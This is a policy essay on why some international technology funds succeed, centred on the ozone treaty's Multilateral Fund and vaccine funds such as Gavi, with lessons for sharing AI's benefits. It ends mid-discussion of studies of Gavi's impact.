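# Why some international technology funds succeed, and what this implies for sharing the benefits of AI

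## What is an international technology fund, and what counts as success?

An international technology fund is a pooled source of money, goods or services that helps countries obtain or adopt a technology they would otherwise get late or not at all. Governments have set up such funds for vaccines, chemicals that do not damage the ozone layer, clean energy and civilian nuclear technology, and may set one up for artificial intelligence. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (February 2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion to build skills, data and computing power in developing countries. The fund was still a proposal in late November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Whether his successor should support it, and in what form, depends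 a good deal on how well earlier funds have worked.

Some international technology funds changed what countries did, some took years to spend much, and some never raised the money their designers counted on. Sorting them into successes and failures is hard because "success" can mean at least five different things.

Many technologies spread without a fund. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two extremes. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for over a century. Doctors adopted forceps widely only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published his own version in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the seat belt spread quickly around the world. Funds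 are mostly for cases in between, where the technology isn't secret but poorer countries have to wait for it because it is too expensive or because they lack trained people or reliable electricity.

### The parts of a fund

The World Bank provides services to 26 large funds of this general type, covering health, climate, food and other areas. Its *Understanding Financial Intermediary Funds* (2024) describes how they usually work. The money generally comes from governments, but it can also come from companies. For example, makers of flu vaccines, tests and drugs that use the World Health Organization's virus-surveillance network together owe $28 million a year towards pandemic preparedness. This is a user levy, a charge on those who profit from a technology or resource.

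A governing board decides what to spend the money on. At the Global Environment Facility, which pays for projects under several environmental treaties, the board is a council of 32 members. Fourteen represent developed countries, 16 represent developing countries and 2 represent economies in transition. These details and those of the flu levy come from the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Executive summary of the compilation of lessons learned* (2023), a comparison of 13 funding mechanisms.

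The trustee holds the fund's money. When the World Bank is the trustee, it keeps the contributions separate from its own assets, invests them, and pays them out when the board tells it to, but it has no vote. A secretariat handles the administrative work.

Implementing agencies, such as UN bodies and development banks, carry out the projects. The Global Environment Facility has 18 of them. An agency develops a proposal with the recipient country, the board approves it, and the trustee transfers the money. The trustee's responsibility ends there, and the agency follows its own procedures for paying suppliers, supervising the work and reporting on results. So a fund is often two or three organisations away from the clinic or power station it pays for, which matters when people want to know who is at fault for a problem.

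Eligibility rules determine who can apply. The Least Developed Countries Fund, which helps countries adapt to climate change, is open only to least developed countries. Finally, evaluators check whether the money did any good. Evaluators of the Global Environment Facility's Small Grants Programme have repeatedly asked whether it costs too much to deliver small sums to villages, and have mostly concluded that the results justify the cost.

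### Pledges, payments and replenishments

A grant is money the recipient keeps, and a loan is money it must repay. Most of the World Bank's 26 funds receive and give out grants, though a few also lend or guarantee other people's loans. The choice between grants and loans matters most for the poorest countries. Returns on AI investment there are too low to attract enough private money, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the report behind the proposed AI fund. A government that borrows to build a data centre must repay the loan and pay for electricity even if the centre earns nothing.

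Money moves through a fund in several stages, and a headline about the fund's size can refer to any of them. The first is a pledge, which the glossary in the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* defines as "a Donor's expression of interest to make a Contribution". The donor then signs a contribution agreement, which is legally binding and fixes the amount, currency and payment dates, though some contributions still depend on a vote in the donor's legislature. Once the money is available, the board can commit it to a project, and the trustee then transfers it to an agency, which may take years to spend it. A fund can therefore accurately report billions in pledges when very little has been built.

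Contributions also differ in who chooses the amount. An agreed scale sets the size of assessed contributions, which is how UN members share the cost of the organisation's regular budget. Donors decide how much to give in voluntary contributions, and can give nothing. Voluntary contributions are the norm. The World Bank's glossary has more than forty terms, including one for past-due contributions, but none for assessed contributions. Assessment gives a fund an amount to plan around and a debt to collect, but it doesn't guarantee payment, since states fall behind on their UN dues too.

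Funds that rely on voluntary contributions usually make their income more regular through replenishment, in which donors meet every three to five years to pledge the fund's next budget. The Global Environment Facility does this every four years, and its round for 2022 to 2026 raised a record $5.3 billion. The Least Developed Countries Fund and the related Special Climate Change Fund have no such schedule, and the Convention on Biological Diversity describes donor support for both as unpredictable. A schedule may help bring in money, but donors also tend to create schedules for funds they already care about, and the Special Climate Change Fund's narrow remit may have put them off anyway.

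### Five tests of success

A fund can succeed in any of these senses:

1. It was capitalised. The money its designers planned for arrived.
2. It delivered. The goods, training or equipment reached the countries that were supposed to get them.
3. The technology spread because of it. More people used the technology, or used it sooner, than would have done without the fund.
4. It lasted. The benefits continued after the first round of money ran out, because donors paid again, or recipients took over the cost, or the job was finished.
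5. It brought states into an agreement, or kept them there.

Each requires different evidence, which is harder to find after the first two. A trustee's accounts settle the first. The World Bank is trustee of the Pandemic Fund, which pays for outbreak preparedness in poorer countries, and must report to the fund's board each year how much money was received, paid out and left over (World Bank, 2025). Those figures don't show whether a country has become better at detecting outbreaks.

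A fund can do well on some of these tests and badly on others, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 states agree to share earthquake readings openly, and a Seismic Fund buys monitoring stations for those that cannot afford them. Donors pledge $1 billion and pay $900 million over five years. Agencies install 9,500 of the 10,000 planned stations, and the share of dangerous fault lines being monitored in the recipient countries rises from 10% to 60%. But the price of sensors collapses during those five years, and the share rises from 10% to 50% in similar countries outside the scheme. At the second replenishment, donors have turned to other priorities and pledge $150 million. Because nobody budgeted for spare parts, a third of the stations have stopped working by year eight.

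Eleven governments that had always treated seismic data as a military secret, because it can reveal an underground nuclear test, joined the agreement in order to get the stations, and they still share their readings. The Seismic Fund passes the first, second and fifth tests, does poorly on the third and fails the fourth. This record might disappoint a seismologist but convince an arms-control negotiator that the $900 million was extremely well spent.

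The opposite is also possible. States might join a treaty because they were promised money that never comes. The fund would then pass the fifth test while failing the first, though probably only for some years.

### What would have happened anyway

The third test depends on what the same countries would have done without the fund. Nobody can observe this, a difficulty known as the attribution problem, so most people who claim a fund succeeded assume, without saying so, that it passes the test.

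In the invented case, the fund would report that coverage rose by 50 percentage points, at a cost of $18 million per point. Similar countries outside the scheme gained 40 points with no help. If they are a fair guide, the fund added only 10 points, at a cost of $90 million per point, five times the reported figure.

The countries outside the scheme may not be a fair comparison, though, and the error could run either way. If the fund chose countries with competent ministries and good roads, they might have pulled ahead anyway, and even 10 points is too high. If it chose the hardest places, 10 is too low. The fund's bulk orders may also have caused the collapse in sensor prices, in which case countries outside the scheme benefited too and the comparison leaves out the fund's largest effect. Perhaps the recipients would have reached 60% by themselves three years later, and the fund brought that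 forward. Three years could mean a great many lives saved if the technology is a vaccine, but might be a poor use of money if it is a gadget that gets cheaper every year.

If governments had launched an international seat belt fund in 1960, for example, it could have reported rapid adoption around the world, even though most of that adoption would have happened without it.

Shared funding also makes it hard to tell what a fund achieved. The Global Environment Facility aims for $7 from other sources for every dollar of its own. When a project succeeds, it is hard to tell how much the Facility's money contributed, or whether the partners would have spent theirs anyway. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, some of the partners' money also fails to arrive once projects begin. The fifth test is difficult to apply for a similar reason. A government that joined a treaty with a fund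 attached might have joined without one, and it has good reason not to admit this while the money is being negotiated.

A large budget therefore proves little. It shows that donors were willing to pay, which may be because the fund works, the cause is popular, or the problem is enormous. The 26 funds the World Bank serves transferred $10.1 billion to implementing agencies in fiscal year 2024. This figure measures how much money left the trustee's accounts, so it is good evidence on the first test and some evidence on the second.

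Comparing funds helps somewhat. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) examines nine funds chosen to be as different as possible, because features shared by the effective ones might carry over to AI. It suggests that a fund's design may matter more than its size. It rightly calls its patterns hypotheses, since nine funds that differ in dozens of ways cannot show which difference made some more effective. The sample also leaves out the ozone treaty's fund and the technical help that comes with nuclear inspections, as does the Convention on Biological Diversity's comparison of 13 mechanisms. In those two cases, sharing a technology was most directly tied to limits on what states could do, so they are the most relevant to any deal over AI.

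### AI benefit-sharing and safety bargains

AI benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, which includes sharing computing power and other inputs, access to AI systems, and money. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as fair distribution "under conditions of safety", and includes stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities. The wider definition is easier to reason with because whether sharing and safety go together is disputed.

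A safety bargain is an agreement in which some states accept limits or checks on AI and receive benefits in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) raises benefit-sharing as a way to draw in states that are not at the forefront of AI development. Attribution affects bargaining power here, because a government is unlikely to give up much for something it can already buy. Dennis and colleagues point out that markets may spread AI's benefits without any special effort, and that the best-known chatbots are already available in most countries.

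### The cases

Eight funds and programmes supply most of the evidence. They differ most in what they ask for in return.

| Fund or programme | Founded | Technology | Source of money | Obligation attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation | 1957 | Nuclear power, medicine and farming methods | Mostly voluntary contributions | Peaceful use only, with inspections where the rules require them |
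| Multilateral Fund (ozone treaty) | 1991 | Substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals | Assessed contributions from developed countries | Phase out the old chemicals on a timetable |
| Gavi | 2000 | Childhood and other vaccines | Voluntary pledges, some turned into bonds | Pay a rising share of vaccine costs |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | 2002 | Drugs, tests and bed nets | Voluntary pledges | Meet agreed targets and share costs |
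| Benefit-sharing Fund of the plant treaty | 2004, when the treaty took effect | Crop seeds and breeding | User levy and donations | Companies must pay on some products bred from shared seed |
| Green Climate Fund | 2010 | Clean energy and climate adaptation | Voluntary pledges | Project terms only |
| UN Technology Bank | 2016 | Science and technology for the least developed countries | Voluntary contributions | None |
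| COVAX | 2020 | COVID-19 vaccines | Donations, and advance payments from richer countries | No treaty obligation |

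## Why did the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund work?

The Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs break apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 scientists announced that a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the use of CFCs.

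India and China at first stayed out of the treaty. Developing countries had done little to cause the problem, and the 1987 text offered them help with new technology but no particular sum of money. India and China led other developing countries in demanding that rich countries pay all the extra costs of giving up the chemicals (Kelly 2004, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank). In June 1990, governments meeting in London amended the treaty to create the Fund. They agreed that its first three-year budget would be $240 million instead of $160 million if India and China ratified the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

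This is unusually good evidence that a fund brought states into a treaty, but it isn't conclusive. Even a government that meant to join eventually had good reason to refuse at first as a way to bargain, and the treaty's trade penalties were starting to take effect in the same years.

### Deadlines, money and votes

The Fund exists to help countries meet binding deadlines. Developed countries had to give up the main ozone-damaging chemicals by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year had until 2010, which gave them time to meet basic needs and to learn from the countries that went first. When Kelly wrote, 130 of the treaty's 187 members qualified for the later deadline. The early limits were fairly mild, which made it easier for cautious governments to join. Members tightened the timetable five times between 1990 and 1999 as the science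 and the substitutes improved.

A country that wants money draws up a national programme with one of four implementing agencies: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization or the UN Environment Programme. The programme sets out who uses the chemicals, what could replace them and which laws the government plans to pass. The agency then proposes projects, such as converting a factory. Staff at the Fund's secretariat in Montreal check each proposal. Kelly found that they often reduce the amount requested, because many of the costs firms claim are not really extra.

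An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries makes the decision. If members cannot reach consensus, they can vote, but a decision then needs two thirds of all votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can overrule the other. By 2004 no issue had gone to a vote. Equal seats cannot fully explain the fund's success, since the Green Climate Fund has them too and has been much slower. But they did affect the kind of funding recipients got. Some donors wanted to offer loans as well as grants, and the two groups argued for more than a decade without agreeing, so recipients kept getting grants.

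The Fund also pays for a national ozone unit in each recipient country, a small government office that collects data, drafts regulations and deals with the agencies. The Committee agreed to fund these offices even though the original list of eligible costs did not include them and several donors doubted that they were worth the money. A 2001 survey that Kelly describes found that units in Africa and Latin America averaged at most two permanent staff. But without them, many governments would have had nobody responsible for meeting the deadlines, and customs officers would have had nobody to ask whether a shipment was legal.

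Developed countries contribute according to the UN's scale of assessments. A donor may spend up to 20% of its share on its own projects in developing countries, if the Committee approves them. According to ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004), donors had paid over 92% of what they agreed for 1991 to 2003, excluding disputed amounts. Twenty of the 51 donors still owed something, some because the Fund's treasurer had never sent them a request.

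The scale sets each donor's share of the budget but not the total. Every three years, a technical panel of the treaty estimates how much developing countries will need to meet their next deadlines, and governments use that estimate to negotiate the budget. They can agree on less than the panel estimated, and have done so.

The Fund originally paid for projects one at a time, so a country could convert one factory while another expanded. In 2001 the Committee began moving to national and sector-wide plans, in which a government promises to reduce total use year by year and receives its money in instalments. Independent verifiers check the figures before the next instalment. This condition is fairly strict, but the government had already promised to meet it when it joined the treaty.

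### What a factory receives

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs of switching away from the chemical, once both sides have agreed what counts as extra. For example, a hypothetical refrigerator factory that uses 80 tonnes of CFCs a year needs $1.2 million of new equipment to switch. More expensive materials add $0.3 million to its running costs over the limited period that the Fund covers, but the new process saves $0.2 million by wasting less. A company from a developed country owns 20% of the factory, and the Fund doesn't pay that company's share.

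| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $1.20 million |
| Extra running costs | + $0.30 million |
| Savings | − $0.20 million |
| Incremental cost | $1.30 million |
| Foreign owner's 20% share | − $0.26 million |
| Grant | $1.04 million |

Dividing $1.04 million by 80,000 kilograms gives $13 for each kilogram of CFCs that the factory stops using each year. The Committee sets a ceiling on this figure for each industry. The ceiling for household refrigerators in the CFC years was $13.76 per kilogram, so the invented factory would just qualify. For a wholly local firm with the same costs, the figure would be $16.25 per kilogram. The ceiling would normally limit that firm's grant to about $1.1 million, and the firm would have to find the other $0.2 million itself.

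The rule kept costs down in two ways. It prevented firms from using the treaty to get a free modern factory, because the Fund deducts savings and excludes upgrades unrelated to the chemical. The ceiling also gave agencies a reason to look for cheap conversions. But this led them to big factories first, since a workshop with six employees may cost far more per kilogram to convert. Kelly thought it regrettable that the Fund had started without a plan for such firms. Sector-wide plans later helped, because an agency could average the cost of converting many small firms with that of firms that were cheaper to convert.

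Calculating incremental cost involves much judgement. In the early 1990s nobody knew what many of the substitutes would cost or how well they would work. Kelly reports that, as a result, countries' first phase-out schedules were often far too cautious or far too optimistic. The method was probably workable because the equipment was ordinary and the engineers on both sides could estimate its price.

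### Why a country would join

An ozone layer protects everyone, including people in countries that did nothing to save it. A government that thinks only of its own costs may therefore prefer to stay outside a treaty and let others do the work. The economist Scott Barrett explained how payments and trade penalties can change this. In a simple version of his argument, call the cost of complying *c*, the payment a country receives *p*, and the trade losses it avoids by joining *t*. The country joins when

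*p* + *t* > *c*.

Suppose that complying would cost a country $500 million and that staying out would cost it $150 million in lost trade. With no payment, it stays out. A payment of $400 million brings it in, since $550 million is more than $500 million. Payment alone would have to exceed $500 million, and a shrewd government might hold out for a good deal more. (A large country also gets some benefit from its own cuts, which makes joining slightly more attractive than the formula suggests.)

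The promise to pay incremental costs brought *p* close to *c* for most developing countries, so a fairly small trade penalty was enough to make joining worthwhile.

The penalty was a ban on trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members. By 1993 they could not export CFCs to them either, and were beginning to ban imports of non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it kept to the treaty's limits. According to Kelly, negotiators wanted the ban because firms in non-member countries would otherwise have had an incentive to produce more and undercut firms that obeyed the rules. The ban therefore protected members' industries as well as putting pressure on outsiders, which made the threat to enforce it easier to believe.

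The trade ban's force depended on how many countries had joined the treaty. An outsider loses little if a dozen small countries refuse to trade with it, but a great deal if all its main customers do. The treaty could take effect only once it had at least eleven members accounting for two thirds of world consumption of ozone-damaging chemicals, so the ban covered a large market from the start. Each new member then increased the trade that outsiders stood to lose. Exporters could have a lot at stake. India, for example, sold about 60% of its output of these chemicals abroad in 1998, after it had joined.

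### How much did the money do?

The Fund had an easier task than most. According to a World Bank report that Kelly cites, ozone-damaging chemicals were not central to any economy, and industry found substitutes for many uses at modest cost. There were also few producers. Some scholars Kelly cites argue that the richest users of CFCs would have complied without any enforcement, because they gained more from a healthy ozone layer than they paid to protect it. If so, the treaty only recorded what those countries would have done anyway.

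This is a good explanation of why rich countries acted and why they were willing to pay others to do the same. It is less convincing for poor countries, which had more urgent things to spend money on. The substitutes also weren't cheap for everybody. After 1996, smugglers sold CFCs into rich countries because the legal replacements for topping up old refrigerators and air conditioners cost more. If customers in rich countries bought smuggled CFCs to save money, factories in poorer countries were unlikely to switch early on their own.

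The Fund's money made the clearest difference in closing CFC plants. China became the world's largest CFC producer after the rich countries stopped production. The Fund agreed to pay China $150 million over 11 years to close all its plants and end 45,000 tonnes of production, and to pay India $82 million to end over 22,000 tonnes. This is between $3 and $4 per kilogram, much less than for converting the refrigerator factory in the invented example, though the plant and factory figures measure different things. Closing plants also affected their customers. An ozone official in Mongolia said in 2001 that the country expected to receive no more of one common CFC from Russia, where a separate scheme had helped to end production the year before.

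Even here it's hard to say what the money added. India and China had already accepted a 2010 deadline, so they would have had to close the plants eventually. But they had accepted the deadline partly because of the Fund. The payments probably helped mainly by getting the two countries to join the treaty, and then by making the deadlines affordable enough to keep.

The Fund credits itself with more than this. Many ozone-damaging chemicals are also strong greenhouse gases, and the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the cost of the Fund's climate benefits at $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. It also estimates that developing countries avoided 51.1 billion tonnes of emissions between 1995 and 2021. Dividing the $3.9 billion that the Fund has disbursed by those tonnes gives almost the same price, so the calculation appears to attribute the whole reduction to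 the Fund, including whatever the trade ban and falling prices would have achieved without it. If the Fund caused only a tenth of the reduction, the price would be about $0.75 per tonne, which is still very cheap.

The payments, the trade ban and the substitutes probably depended on each other. Without the payments, the ban would have looked like rich countries punishing poor ones for a problem the rich had caused, and India and China might have stayed out of the treaty for years. The payments would have had to be larger if there had been no ban, and might have been too large for any donor to consider if there had been no affordable substitutes.

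### What the evaluators found

The Danish consultancy COWIconsult carried out the first external evaluation in 1995, which Kelly summarises. It compared projects in foam, refrigeration and solvents, allowing for their size, and found no significant difference in cost-effectiveness between the World Bank and the two UN agencies that did similar work. It credited the Committee's reviews with keeping ineligible costs out. It also found that some governments felt little commitment to their national programmes, which caused expensive delays. The treaty's members turned the evaluation's advice into 21 actions and reported 11 of them wholly or partly complete by 1998. People involved with the Fund told Kelly that COWIconsult's ties to the agencies had made it hard to judge them severely.

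Kelly's own evaluation relied on documents, interviews and attendance at a Committee meeting. Kelly reported that world consumption of ozone-damaging chemicals had fallen by more than 90%, and that the World Bank had used 40% of the Fund's money to achieve about 70% of its reductions. However, the Bank had chosen the largest factories in the larger countries, where each tonne tends to cost less to remove. COWIconsult's comparison, which allowed for project size, suggests that this choice explains most of the gap. Kelly's unit at the Bank had some independence because it reported directly to the board, but the Bank was the largest recipient of the Fund's money.

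In 2004, ICF Consulting evaluated the Fund more broadly for the treaty's members. It interviewed people involved, studied a sample of countries and used its own judgement to grade the Fund from one to five in 23 areas, such as the quality of project reviews and the speed of payments. It concluded that the Fund had been very successful in phasing out the chemicals and helping countries comply. Most of its criticisms were administrative. It found, for example, that new Committee members struggled to learn the precedents and that agencies did not always apply the lessons of delayed projects to later ones.

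MOPAN, a network of 19 countries that assesses the international organisations they pay for, reviewed the Multilateral Fund's work from 2017 to mid-2019. Its report, *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), found that the Fund had met or was on course to meet the vast majority of its targets with a small budget and staff, including 13 professionals who ran the secretariat. The assessors thought much less of the Fund's own evaluations, which tended to report results without explaining them. They drew on 64 documents, 27 interviews and a survey of 87 of the Fund's partners, of whom 36 replied.

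This last criticism matters for anyone who wants to copy the Fund. The evaluations all found that the money arrived, the projects took place and the chemicals disappeared from legal use. None of them estimates what developing countries would have done under the treaty without the Fund, or with the Fund but without the trade ban. They are therefore better evidence of how well the Fund was managed than of what caused the phase-out. The Fund appointed a permanent evaluation officer only in 1999, and Committee members argued for years about how independent the officer should be. According to the Fund, the Committee approved a policy in 2025 that separates evaluation from routine monitoring and gives the officer more independence.

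### The factories nobody had reported

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Production should have ended almost completely by 2010, leaving only a slow leak from old buildings and refrigerators. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues found that emissions had risen by roughly a quarter after 2012. Someone was making CFC-11 again without any government having reported it.

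The treaty's members asked their scientific panel to investigate. The panel's interim findings appear in a 2019 meeting record from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. They drew on work by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, who had used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Foam makers in China had been buying illegal CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

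This was a failure of the bargain in the country that had received the most money, though the emissions were small compared with the hundreds of thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 that the world emitted each year in the late 1980s. The Fund had paid registered plants to close, which gave it no hold over unregistered ones. A one-off payment also doesn't remove the temptation to cheat if the old chemical remains cheaper to use. ICF Consulting had warned in 2004 that countries might slip back once the funding ended. MOPAN treated CFC-11 as the main exception to the Fund's record of lasting results, and advised the Fund to give more attention to whether they would last.

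Scientists caught the cheating by measuring the air. This worked because CFC-11 persists for decades and mixes through the whole atmosphere, and because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Other parts of the world have fewer stations. At the treaty's annual meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments discussed building more in the regions that lack them but could not agree on the arrangements. Possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Governments also discussed another gap between reported and measured emissions, this one for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas.

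### The Fund now

Donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Fund by 2025, and it had disbursed $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86% of them were complete. The Fund puts the total reduction in production and consumption at 510,094 tonnes, weighted by how much each chemical damages the ozone layer. This total counts some chemicals twice because it adds production to consumption, but the main CFCs are no longer used legally in developing countries.

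The Fund now also helps countries cut hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which many factories adopted to replace CFCs and their immediate successors. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce them under the Kigali Amendment. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all the countries bound by the first targets have met them, and world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. The Fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total.

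From 1994 to 2020, each of the fund's three-year budgets was between $440 million and $573 million. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. On 7 November 2026, governments agreed on a smaller budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets.

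The technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed budget is between 41% and 57% of that. Many delegates said it fell short of what developing countries would need, EcoPortal reported, while the Ozone Secretariat called the support adequate. Donors had some reason to give less, because $335 million was left unspent and can pay for projects as well as new money can. But it can be spent only once, so donors will have to give much more in the next round to keep the budget level. Most developing countries must make their first 10% cut in HFCs by 2029, the last year of the new budget.

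## Why did Gavi and the Global Fund deliver, and why did COVAX fall short?

The Multilateral Fund pays countries to give something up, under a treaty with deadlines. Gavi, which pays for vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria have no such treaty. They supply goods that governments in poor countries already want, and mainly ask recipients to share the cost. We can therefore learn a lot from them about whether a fund can deliver a technology, but almost nothing about whether it can buy a political concession.

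Gavi replaced the Children's Vaccine Initiative, which UN agencies, foundations and companies had launched in 1990 with much the same aim. The initiative achieved little because its partners could not agree (Shastry and Tortorice, 2021, *Effective Foreign Aid*). The Gates Foundation founded Gavi in 2000 with the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's agency UNICEF and the World Bank, and provided money for it. The Global Fund followed in 2002, when AIDS was killing about two million people a year and few Africans could get the drugs that kept patients in rich countries alive.

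### How the money reaches a clinic

At first, Gavi supported only the 74 countries with a national income of $1,000 per person or less. A government applies for help with a particular vaccine, outside experts review the application, and UNICEF buys most of the doses. About $10 billion of the first $13 billion Gavi distributed went to vaccines, and the rest paid for things like training, publicity and delivery.

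The Global Fund deals with a wider range of goods, so it asks for more planning. It tells each country roughly how much money to expect. A national committee that includes officials, charities and people living with the diseases then writes a request, which an independent technical panel can send back. The Fund has no offices in recipient countries, so it hires local firms to check spending and results. It pays in instalments and can cut a grant that performs badly.

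The boards of Gavi and the Global Fund both include members from outside government. Gavi's board has 28 members, including five each from donor and recipient governments, two from vaccine makers and one from civil society. Its four founders have a seat each, and nine members are independent. The Global Fund's board has 20 votes. Recipient governments and non-governmental organisations hold ten, and donor governments, companies and foundations hold the other ten. A decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so either group can block it, as at the Multilateral Fund.

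Paying for results is difficult when the recipients report the results themselves. In its early years Gavi gave governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP). In 2008 Stephen Lim and colleagues at the University of Washington compared the governments' figures with household surveys. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys suggested about 7.4 million, a difference worth $130 million at $20 a child. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the gap, but the payments rewarded overcounting. Gavi later changed the scheme so that it no longer relied on governments' figures alone.

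Gavi's cost-sharing rules are simpler. In the version that Shastry and Tortorice describe, the poorest countries pay $0.20 a dose. A combined vaccine against five diseases cost about $1.20 a dose in 2020, so the three doses for one child cost about $3.60, of which the government paid $0.60. Once a country is no longer classed as low-income, its payment rises by 15% a year, which would take it to about $0.40 a dose after five years. When its income passes Gavi's eligibility limit, the payment rises to the full price over five more years, or by about $0.16 a year in this example. The country can then keep buying through UNICEF at Gavi's prices.

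This gives finance ministries years of warning, and it seems to work. A study summarised in Immunization Economics' *Most countries successfully maintained or further improved key outcomes* compared countries that left Gavi with estimates of how they would have done if they had stayed. Most did at least as well as estimated. Countries whose vaccination rates were already unstable or falling before they took over the full cost were at more risk.

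### Vaccine bonds and a guaranteed market

Gavi has two unusual ways of using donors' promises. The first is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which sells bonds and repays them from donors' legally binding pledges, some of which run for 20 years or more. Its first bond raised $1 billion in 2006.

Suppose a donor pledges $100 million a year for 15 years. At an interest rate of 4%, those payments are worth about $1.11 billion today. For safety, IFFIm would borrow only part of that, say 70%, which would give Gavi almost $780 million in the first year instead of $100 million. The earlier money can be worth the interest because children born this year need vaccines this year. Governments with good credit could usually borrow more cheaply themselves and give Gavi the cash. But few would agree to spend 15 years' worth of aid at once, and a binding pledge is harder for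 a later government to cancel.

The second device, an advance market commitment, is a promise to buy a product at a set price if a company makes it. It addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has built a vaccine factory, a large buyer can insist on a price that barely covers the cost of running it. Companies that expect this build too little capacity or none. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows formally how a price fixed in advance can solve the problem, and that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to being ready.

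Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. To receive a share of the money, a company had to offer doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The share was paid as a bonus of $3.50 a dose on the company's early sales. In 2010 Pfizer and GSK each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million.

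| One company's contract | Amount |
|---|---|
| Doses over ten years | 300 million |
| Basic payment at $3.50 a dose | $1,050 million |
| Bonus, paid on about the first 64 million doses | $225 million |
| Total | $1,275 million |
| Average price per dose | $4.25 |

There is suggestive evidence that this commitment sped up supply. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) compares the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi also paid for but without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average about five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If its coverage had grown only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But a comparison of two vaccines can't separate the effect of the commitment from differences in their prices, supply problems or disease burdens. *Unjournal Evals*,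 a set of reviews of the paper, describes the calculation as spreadsheet work.

The commitment almost certainly didn't cause anyone to invent the first vaccines. Pfizer's original version had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and both companies' newer versions were nearly ready. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that donors were giving two very profitable firms a bonus for existing products. The defence is that poor countries needed extra factory capacity, which nobody would build for them without a reliable buyer. Even with the bonus, several countries waited for doses in the early years. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined in 2020 at $2 a dose.

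### How many lives did they save?

Gavi is unusually easy to study because it set a clear income limit for eligibility and introduced different vaccines in different countries at different times. Two studies compared countries that qualified with countries that didn't, another used the differences in timing, and the three got very different results.

*Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019) compared countries just below Gavi's $1,000 income limit with countries just above it, which should be alike in most other ways. Gavi sent the eligible countries enough hepatitis B vaccine for about 75% of infants, but vaccination rates rose by less than 10 percentage points. Most of the aid for cheap, established vaccines therefore appears to have paid for doses that governments would have bought anyway. However, the method measures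 effects only near the income limit, where governments could most easily afford vaccines. It doesn't rule out larger effects in poorer countries or for newer vaccines.

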